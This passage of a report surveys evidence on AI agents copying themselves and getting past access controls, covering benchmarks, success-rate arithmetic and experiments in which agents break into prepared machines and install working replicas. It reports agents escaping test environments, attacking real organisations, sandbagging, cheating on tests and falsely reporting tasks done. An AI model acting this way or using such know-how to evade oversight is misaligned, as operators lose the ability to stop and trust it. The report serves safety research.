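# Self-replication and circumvention of access controls by AI agents: the evidence and what governance would need to cover

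## What does it mean for an AI agent to copy itself or get past access controls?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running programs or using websites. Self-replication is when an agent sets up a working copy of itself, called a replica, on another machine. Access controls are software rules on who may read, change or run something on a computer. An agent usually has to get past these controls to copy itself without permission, and the replica may then run where nobody responsible for the original can stop it.

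John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself, and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and industry figures endorsed, listed self-replication among the dangers of advanced AI (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Practical tests on language models followed in 2023. By May 2026, agents had broken into prepared test machines and left working replicas there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The same year, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

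### What an agent consists of

The basic design of an AI agent has changed little since *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described it for the evaluation organisation now called METR. A program sends the model a text containing the goal, the kinds of action available and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a text describing the next action. The program carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

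The model is a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has that file and a suitable computer can run it. The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, for instance, text files supply a lasting identity and memory, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. An agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to other systems that it has permission to use them. Finally, it needs hardware that can run the model. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two data-centre graphics processors, so it could not run on an ordinary office laptop.

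A complete copy contains much more than one file. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts an agent as self-replicating when, without human supervision, it deploys a functional replica on other machines, including the weights, the application code and the software environment that runs them. The 2026 edition keeps that wording. Pan and colleagues set stricter requirements for the replica. It must run and answer requests, since files on a disk are only a backup. It must also match the original in function, including the ability to replicate again, and keep running if somebody switches the original off.

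None of these definitions mentions credentials, which is a gap if the question is who is responsible for the copy. For example, an agent that handles a company's email may have a key to the company's mail system. A copy without the key can't log in, but a copy with it can read the company's mail from a computer unknown to the company until someone cancels the key, unless the mail system ties the key to one machine.

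### Four kinds of copying

News reports and even research papers use "copying itself" for events that differ a great deal in difficulty and in consequence.

The mildest form of self-copying is starting another session of a hosted model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers while programs elsewhere exchange text with it. An agent can open a second session to run a sub-agent, a helper that handles part of the task. Some of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested could already do this. An agent can also copy its scaffold to another machine and have that copy use the same hosted model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, puts the files that make one such agent distinct at about 50 kilobytes and the weights of a large model at roughly a terabyte, or twenty million times as much. In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to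 put a copy of itself on a rented server, and two agents are running when she wakes up.

A scaffold-only copy is easy to make, but it depends on whoever runs the model. Pan and colleagues left hosted models out of their experiments because the original and the copy both stop when the developer shuts the server down. As the post points out, though, such a copy can use any capable model, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. Lawyers may still want to count scaffold-only copies as replication. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal rules built into the software that agents run on, treats both a copy and a sub-agent with a different function as products of replication and would register both.

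Copying an openly published model is a different case. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so installing one of these models doesn't involve stealing it. An agent that installs one has replicated itself only if it runs on those same weights. In tests by Air and colleagues, agents running on Alibaba's open Qwen models copied their own weights. Agents running on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not transfer their own, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This is evidence that they can break into a machine and install a model, but the model they left there was another company's.

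To self-exfiltrate, a closed model would have to copy its own weights from a file the developer guards to somewhere outside the developer's systems. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike, in a text quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, thinks this is likely impossible to reverse because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to track down. The word "escape" obscures whether the weights have moved, since a model can act over the network, far outside its test environment, while its weights stay where they were. In the 2026 discussion *But have the weights left the server*, one commenter drew this distinction about OpenAI, saying they knew of no disclosure suggesting that any weights had left.

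The last kind is starting a line of replicas in which each new replica copies itself in turn. Air and colleagues call this chain replication and score it separately from a single success, because a replica may answer questions well and still fail to copy itself again. After ten generations, 11 agents are running if each makes only one copy, compared with 2,047 if each makes two.

Autonomous replication and adaptation is broader than any of these. Kinniment and colleagues define it as an agent's ability to make money, buy computing power, install itself on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. They deliberately left out self-exfiltration because weights can also leak or be stolen, and they wanted a standard that would still apply to a model whose weights were already outside its developer's control.

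### Access controls in an office

When a bookkeeper holds her badge to the reader at her firm's entrance, the reader establishes whose badge it is, a step called authentication. The building's computer then looks up which doors the badge may open, which is authorisation. The badge is a credential, and so is the password to her accounting software. The badge opens the finance office but not the server room or the personnel archive, because she doesn't need access to either to keep the books. Security engineers call this least privilege, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extends it to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents well. The firm also has a training room where new staff practise on invented accounts, with no door to the rest of the building and no network connection. This room is a sandbox, meant to contain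 anything that goes wrong inside it.

An AI agent that does bookkeeping is subject to the same arrangement in software. One awkward question is whether it should have its own credentials or use its user's. Standards for this are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and released in February, is a draft concept paper on the subject.

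What an agent can technically do is not always what it is authorised to do. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents come to overstep, the operator's policy determines which actions the agent has authority to take in each situation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead describes an agent's "action space", which is everything it can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Problems arise when an agent can reach actions it has no authority to take. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, gives an everyday example in which an agent has technical access to a social media site so that it can read posts, but lacks permission to publish any. The reverse also happens, when an agent has permission to post but no way to reach the site.

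Now suppose the bookkeeper turns up in the server room. There are three quite different stories about how she got there.

An agent may reach a resource it should not because someone left access open by mistake. For example, an administrator may have forgotten to restrict a folder, or somebody may have failed to remove a sandbox's network connection. The agent does not break any control, and it may not know that the resource is off limits. Using such access demonstrates very little skill, and the first thing to fix is the configuration.

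An agent can also get past access controls by using someone else's credentials, as when it comes across a password in a file while looking for something else and logs in with it. This is like opening a door with a colleague's badge found on a desk. The badge reader works as intended, but the log shows the colleague's name. This case does the most damage to the records, because every system involved logs the access as authorised and attributes it to the wrong party. Limiting what each credential gives access to would reduce the harm, as would storing credentials securely.

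An agent can also get past an access control that is correctly configured, much as a person might pick the lock on a shut door. It does this by exploiting a software flaw to obtain access that the rules deny it. Such an event reveals most about what the agent can do, and more careful configuration alone would not have prevented it.

Real incidents can combine all three. If a summary mentions only that an agent "hacked" something, readers can't tell which of the three occurred, and they need to know that to work out what failed.

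### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An AI system that can copy itself will not necessarily do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February of that year, names three conditions for an AI system to get out of human control, and they apply directly to unauthorised replication. The system needs the capability to do it if it tries, the propensity to do such things without being told to, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence in nearly the same way, into means, motive and opportunity, though its "opportunity" also covers whether an attempt would succeed against the safeguards in place.

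Most published experiments measure capability, either with component tests, which cover one step such as starting a model on a new machine, or with end-to-end tests, in which the agent must complete the whole process unaided. Kinniment and colleagues overrode the models' refusals because they wanted to know what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but the results cannot be used to forecast behaviour. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of earlier studies, which mainly tested whether agents could replicate when told to.

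A person can instruct a model to copy itself even if the model has no propensity to do so on its own. Leike lists such misuse as a route to self-exfiltration, alongside misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intent). When a criminal or a careless enthusiast wants the copies, the only remaining limits are the model's capability and opportunity.

Opportunity is the condition that the people running an agent can change most directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that an agent with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* bases its advice on opportunity because researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities are dangerous or at what level. It recommends not waiting for agreement before restricting what each agent can reach and is allowed to do.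 It acknowledges that an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, and that the temptation to loosen them will grow as agents improve.

The conditions can also interact. *The Missing Boundary* turns three conditions on or off: pressure to finish the task, loss of the operator's restrictions from the agent's working memory, and the presence of an unsafe opening. The eight combinations can show whether one condition causes overstepping by itself or only together with another. An agent that has lost track of a rule needs a different fix from one that breaks a rule still in its working memory, even if both do the same damage.

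### Who might answer for it

Any agent involves four roles. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can stop it. The user gives it tasks. The host owns or provides the computer on which it runs. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm rents a cloud server, installs an agent there that runs on an openly published model, and lets her assign it the monthly accounts. The firm is the operator, she is the user, and the cloud company is the host. The developer may not know that any of them exist. A company testing its own model on its own machines can fill all four roles.

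"Unauthorised" can therefore mean several things. The operator may have approved a copy that the host's terms forbid, or a user may ask for one that the operator would never have allowed. If a replica lands on a machine that an agent broke into, the machine's owner has become a host without agreeing to it, and looks more like a victim than a responsible party. Whether someone could have shut the replica down often bears on whether they are legally liable, but the two questions are separate.

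Copying and access controls both affect whether an operator can shut an agent down. To copy itself without permission, an agent needs access to get its own files out, access to another machine to put them on, and usually an account or money to keep that machine running. Access controls could block any of these steps. Once the copy is running elsewhere, the operator's controls no longer apply to it, so revoking the original agent's access doesn't stop the copy.

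Leike's rule of thumb is that you control a model if it is running on your servers. If it is running on someone else's, you can contact the administrators, but they may not reply, and legally owning the model does not help you stop it quickly. However, METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and this can happen inside a developer's own data centre. The developer can still shut those agents down, but only if it finds out about them.

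Schemes for keeping replicas accountable have the same limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes attaching software to each agent that would check a replication against policy before it happened, register the replica, and block messages for any unregistered replica. A legally responsible person would answer for unregistered replicas too. The paper acknowledges that none of this prevents a person or an AI system from copying an openly published model onto hardware outside the scheme.

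## How is the ability to self-replicate measured?

Researchers measure an agent's ability to self-replicate by giving it tasks on computers they have prepared and counting how many it completes. Most of the published percentages come from tests of parts of the process, so readers need to do some arithmetic to work out what they imply about the whole.

### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. They built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks. The easiest task was finding a password among the files on the agent's machine. A harder one was installing an openly published model on a rented server, using an account the researchers supplied. Human overseers watched the runs, intercepted any email an agent sent to a person, and made up the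 reply.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. No agent got the open model running. Many runs failed because the agent made up a result or kept repeating an action that had already failed. One agent issued an instruction that would have shut down its own scaffold if the scaffold had been on that machine.

The researchers chose tasks that they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent that could replicate and adapt autonomously should pass most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them is probably far from that capability. The researchers drew this conclusion about their four agents but declined to extend it to agents built on the next generation of models.

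Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with a set of tasks on what it called self-proliferation, part of a wider study of dangerous capabilities by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The *RepliBench* page on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks published scores, points out that METR's and DeepMind's sets contain only a few tasks each, which makes progress hard to follow. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many of the early experiments for ignoring whether a copy keeps running and for paying little attention to practical limits such as the cost of computing power.

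### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of component tests. It has 20 task families containing 86 tasks, although AISI's summary gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place. The researchers chose the tasks by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. They started from a successful replication, listed what an agent would need for it, and divided each requirement into smaller ones until they could test them. This produced four domains.

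| Domain | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Strong on renting servers and handling payments, but no success on the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Poor against the more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Weak |
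| Persisting | Build software to a fixed specification for managing a network of machines | Weak |

All of this took place in a sandbox. Where possible, AISI replaced outside companies such as cloud providers and payment processors with simulated versions. For instance, the account task included simulated emails and text messages to confirm the sign-up.

AISI tested seven models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. TakeoverBench lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the top scorer.

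The models did best where a website or program had a clear interface. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple version of the identity check that financial companies run on new customers, though AISI expected that to change soon because image generators had improved since the tests. The models' weakness in the last two domains matters more, because those are the steps that leave a replica running on somebody else's machine.

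### The trend since 2023

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and still struggled to set up replicas and keep access to the machines.

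The 60% figure is an average over separate, simplified tasks, so it doesn't mean that 60% of attempts at self-replication would succeed. Like the other trend figures, it is based on the average success rate over ten attempts at each task. The April results instead use pass@10, which counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, its pass@10 on that task is above 99.9%, so "15 of 20" and "60%" should not be plotted on the same graph.

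These scores are also old. The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and TakeoverBench's page showed that the published RepliBench results had gone 13 months without an update. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores probably understate what current ones could do on the same tasks.

### SOCK

SOCK, by Raizada and colleagues, is a smaller benchmark with five tasks, ranging from copying a file within one folder to placing a copy in a neighbouring sandbox on the same network. Eight models made 26 of a possible 40 passes (65%). The overall score also rewards speed, economy and attracting little notice, so a model can pass more tasks and still rank lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and came last with 7.58 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. Raizada and colleagues explain that the score measures efficiency, and that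 one or two very low task scores can pull down the average. The number of passes is a better measure of whether an agent can replicate at all. But it is weak evidence of self-replication as Pan and colleagues define it, because the agent only has to copy its code or program file, and no task requires it to set up a working model on another machine.

### What the percentages mean

Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task on any one attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10, so the chance of at least one success is:

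pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

An agent scores 50% on pass@10 if it succeeds in about 6.7% of its attempts, or one in 15, because its chance of failing all ten is then 0.933^10, or about 50%. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts scores 89%.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If an agent fails for the same reason every time, ten attempts are no better than one. A score for a task family is also ambiguous if it is an average over several tasks. An average of 50% could come from an agent that scores 50% on every task, or from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

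Whether pass@10 is too generous depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that can try again unnoticed needs only one success, and somebody running a hundred agents needs only one of them to succeed. If each has a 1% chance of completing the whole process, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But a failed attempt in the real world may get an account closed or alert an administrator, which would prevent further attempts.

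Small numbers of runs also make success rates uncertain. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, its estimated success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 99%. With 40 successes in 50 runs, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 66% to 90%. An agent that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

Repeating each task more times doesn't make the estimate much more precise if there are few tasks. AISI calculates its margin of error from how much success rates vary between tasks, because it wants to know how a model would do on such tasks in general. If success rates on 11 tasks had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of their average would be 12 points, however many times researchers repeated each task. A five-point gap between two models would then be very weak evidence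 that one is better at such tasks.

### Component tests and end-to-end tests

Self-replication requires several steps in a row, so an agent's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that completes each of five steps 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5 = 0.59). With ten steps, the figure is 35%.

If an agent scores exactly 50% pass@10 on each of five steps, its chance of success on a single attempt is 6.7% per step. If one failure ends the whole process, the agent completes all five steps in about one of every 740,000 runs. If it can try each step up to ten times, it succeeds in about one of every 32. The same test scores are consistent with both results, and which one applies depends on whether the agent notices its own mistakes and whether anyone is there to stop it.

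Component tests can overstate the danger because each one starts the agent on a clean machine, with a clear instruction and whatever the earlier steps should have produced. In a real replication attempt, the agent would start each step from its own earlier work, including any mistakes. It would also have to go unnoticed throughout, as AISI observes, and most component tests don't include a security team looking for it.

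AISI argues that a model that cannot do all of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, and that a developer can use this as evidence that the model is safe in this respect. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a substantial gap between being able to do the component tasks and being able to replicate.

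This makes the benchmark most informative when models fail it, because a low score offers some reassurance that they can't self-replicate. That reassurance disappears as scores rise, but a high score is not equally firm evidence that they can. Only end-to-end tests can settle that, and Air and colleagues have since run such tests.

A low score on a component test is reassuring only if the agent needs to complete that step, so these tests can understate the danger. An agent on an openly published model doesn't have to get weights past a developer's defences, and neither does a scaffold-only copy, so failure at that task doesn't limit them. The identity check stopped every model in April 2025, but AISI says the models would face this barrier "without human enablers". A person could pass the check on an agent's behalf, so an agent with one willing human helper may be much more capable than its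 weakest score suggests.

Multiplying average scores can also understate an agent's chance of completing every step. The calculation treats the steps as unrelated, but an agent that copes well with one unfamiliar server will probably cope with the next. Suppose half of all target machines are easy, and an agent completes all five steps on those and none on the rest. It averages 50% on each step, so multiplication predicts success on about 3% of machines, but the agent actually succeeds on 50%.

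### Getting a model to do its best

A model's score depends on its scaffold, its instructions, and how much time and computing power it gets. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test set-up. It also cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed once they have them.

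AISI has measured how much the scaffold affects success rates on other kinds of task. On a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the average success rate with the best scaffold by outside developers was almost 40% higher than that of the best model with a basic scaffold. On cybersecurity tasks, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text as before. There is no reason to expect replication tasks to be different.

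AISI says it may be underestimating models' maximum capabilities. It often cannot train a model further for a task, doesn't give models as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a special scaffold. A determined operator with an openly published model could do all three.

Further training can affect test results even when it isn't aimed at replication. Kinniment and colleagues tested a pre-release version of GPT-4 alongside the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks. This is thin evidence because each task was run only once, but it was enough for the researchers to say that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model.

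Refusing or avoiding a task also lowers a model's score, and the score alone doesn't distinguish either from inability. In one of the 2023 runs, the overseers had to override refusals in about 6% of the agent's actions. AISI saw less obvious forms of avoidance in 2025, when some models reported a task complete without having done anything and others skipped a part that seemed ethically dubious.

For these reasons, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds, since an agent that completes a task can do at least that. The paper adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent can do outside the test conditions.

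Evaluators need to check even successful runs, because an agent may have found a way around the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up the answers.

### Simulated services

A simulated cloud provider differs from a real one in ways that are hard to list in advance. A real company has a fraud department, changes its website without notice, and may phone the customer. An agent that can open an account with the simulated company may well fail to open one with a real company. The simulation can also be harder than reality, since it offers only the routes its designers thought of.

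Testing on real services is the obvious remedy, but it can harm people outside the test if something goes wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran its cybersecurity tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tasks, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

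In September 2026 AISI took the opposite approach with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using language models to simulate the whole environment so that the agent could not affect any real system. It also turned off the filters that normally block attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this let it measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Such a test is safe and gives useful evidence about propensity, but much weaker evidence of capability. The language models may simulate a computer inaccurately, so an attack that works in the simulation might fail on a real one.

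### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that the model may notice that the setting is artificial. Some models in the RepliBench tests recognised that they were in a simulated environment and then refused to finish the task. In separate research on sabotage, AISI found that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell a test from real use when researchers prompted them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) now measures how well leading models recognise tests.

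A model that suspects a capability test is fake usually scores lower. If it stops because the server looks fake, it gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know how to use a server. Researchers worry more about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance to hide an ability. AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and that the methods for catching it work less well on complicated tasks. It then ran an automated check of more than 2,700 records of its own past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The check would miss a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

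The effect on propensity is harder to predict. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or act recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But the paper also cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

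Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't settle whether it behaved well because it knew it was in a test. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents would help cover up crimes, researchers repeated some of their tests with an added instruction to say whether the situation was a test or real. GPT-5.2 answered that it was a test in seven of ten runs and was unsure in the other three. But the records showed models treating the added instruction itself as a sign of a test. The study therefore reaches no conclusion on whether the models behaved well in the original experiment because they knew it was a test.

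## Have AI agents copied themselves in experiments?

AI agents have copied themselves in experiments, but only on computers that researchers had prepared, and nearly always because the researchers told them to. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first end-to-end success in December 2024. Since then, agents have broken into machines to leave copies there, and some of those copies have made further copies. But in every experiment, the researchers supplied something that an agent outside a laboratory would have to find for itself.

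### Two open models at Fudan University

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. A model's size is usually measured by its count of parameters, the numbers in its weights. Neither model was among the strongest of its time.

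The researchers put each model in a scaffold that let it run commands on a computer, and started it in the folder that held its own weights and program files. They told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" but not how to do so, and nobody helped the agent once it had started. The computer was isolated and had eight data-centre graphics processors, enough to run two agents at once. The researchers restored the computer to its original state after every trial.

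A trial counted as a success if it ended with a working, independent replica. Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1 in five of ten. With only ten trials each, the true rates could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen2.5, and from 19% to 81% for Llama 3.1.

The words "local device" in the order mean that the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so these trials fall short of self-replication in the sense of setting up a copy on another machine. The researchers had begun with two computers on a local network, and an agent did copy itself from one to the other. They then moved to the single isolated machine for safety, and the 50% and 90% figures come from trials on that machine.

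The failures show that these models were near the limit of their ability. In three trials, Llama 3.1 never worked out how to do the task. For example, it did not recognise that a working copy needs a running model as well as a scaffold, and it kept trying to get an answer from a copy that had no model. In another failed trial, an agent ended the attempt by shutting down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle. One of METR's agents nearly made a similar mistake in 2023.

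Some successful trials took more than 30 steps, and the agents dealt with problems nobody had prepared them for. When the machine lacked the standard programs for a routine check, one agent wrote a substitute and got it working after about seven rounds of corrections.

The researchers also tried two harder scenarios. In one, they added code that ordered the agent to copy itself when somebody shut it down, and a replica was still running after the original had stopped. Because the agent was ordered to do this, the result does not show an agent resisting shutdown on its own initiative. In the other scenario, they told the agent to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. Both models managed this at least once.

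### The extension to 32 systems

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 open models, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each model used the same scaffold and had ten trials with a time limit, which was two hours for the largest models.

The target this time was a container, an isolated space on a server that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers gave the agent access to the container but installed only basic software on it. The agent had to log in, move its files across, identify any missing software, and get both the model and the scaffold running. A trial succeeded if both parts of the copy responded to requests.

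Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate in the same study for a Qwen2.5 model with only 32 billion parameters, so size does not fully explain the results. General ability also made a difference, as no system succeeded if its model averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a public test of reasoning, language and other skills.

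Some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves, since ten failures don't rule out a modest success rate. A better scaffold might have raised the number that succeeded. The researchers published their scaffold so that others could repeat the tests, and criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for giving too little detail about their own.

Some agents also succeeded on harder targets with missing software, a restricted network or too little storage space. The study also reports a few cases in which agents copied themselves without being explicitly told to, which is evidence about their propensity to self-replicate as well as their capability.

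### Did these agents cross a red line?

Both Fudan papers call self-replication a "red line", meaning a capability AI systems should never be allowed to acquire. The first paper's title states that AI systems have already crossed it.

There are two main objections to these experiments. Air and colleagues point out that earlier experiments gave the agent access to the target machine, so they don't show that an agent can get onto a machine without the owner's permission. The agents were also acting on instructions, so the trials measured their ability to copy themselves, not their tendency to do so uninstructed.

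A more practical objection is that anyone able to give these agents the order could have copied the files and started a second agent by hand. The agents demonstrated a real skill, but in this set-up it added little to what that person could already do.

In the December 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues base their case largely on the AI companies' own standards. OpenAI had listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and the models in the experiment received only a one-sentence order. Two models weaker than OpenAI's and Google's flagships, which millions of developers could download, copied themselves in most of their trials, even though both companies had reported that their flagships were far from being able to do so.

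The researchers also argue that who gave the order in the laboratory matters little, because elsewhere it could come from many sources. A malicious operator could build it into a scaffold, or an agent could come across it in online text. Neither model refused the order in any trial, and the researchers recommend that developers train future models to refuse.

This argument holds up well on the narrow definition, because by late 2024 downloadable models could set up working copies of themselves when told to. The comparison with OpenAI and Google is weaker, because those companies used different tasks and scaffolds, and nobody ran their hosted models on the Fudan task. The results therefore do not show that Llama 3.1 was better at replicating than OpenAI's o1.

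The paper's wider predictions go far beyond its evidence. Pan and colleagues warn that AI systems might "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings", but no agent in the study had to earn money, rent a computer or avoid being noticed. They leave for later research whether an agent could replicate if it first had to obtain resources.

### Breaking in as well as copying

The Fudan agents never had to get past an access control meant to keep them out. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, added that step in the May 2026 study by Air and colleagues.

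Most runs used two containers on one server. The agent ran in one, and the other hosted a website in which the researchers had deliberately left a security flaw. In a prompt, the researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in, find a credential, and use it to install a complete copy of the model and its scaffold. They did not tell it what the flaw was, and nobody intervened during the run. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights instead of their own.

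| Model | Weights installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
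| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

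The highest figure, 81%, which people often quote, is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a machine and installed another company's model. The highest rate at which a model copied itself is 33%, for the Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters, which needs only one data-centre graphics processor. It did better than the much larger Qwen3.5 model, but the samples are too small to be sure that it is more capable.

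Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline success rates, which makes sense for measuring capability. The rate across all runs shows how often such an order would have worked, and for GPT-5.4 it was less than half as high. The researchers don't consider refusals much of a safeguard, however. Whether a model refused depended partly on how they worded the task, and anyone who holds an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

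Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33% in seven. The difference between Anthropic's models is too large to be explained by chance, as the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory".

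Almost all of the improvement across Anthropic's models was in copying rather than hacking. The three Claude models took full control of the target in 108 of the 109 runs in which they did not refuse. Opus 4 did so every time, but it transferred the weights in only 8 of its 36 runs, and only two of those ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36. The break-in was too easy for the experiment to detect progress in hacking among these models, but the results do show rapid progress at setting up a copy, which AISI's component tests in 2025 had found to be one of the models' main weaknesses.

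The larger Qwen3.5 model also usually failed after the break-in. In the 47 runs where it did not refuse, it gained full control of the target in 30 and ended up with a working copy in nine. It was supposed to hand the copying to a sub-agent, but in half of the 30 runs the sub-agent never started. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to file transfers that took too long or sub-agents that ran out of working memory. If they are right, a better scaffold could raise the success rate without improving the model.

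### Copies that make copies

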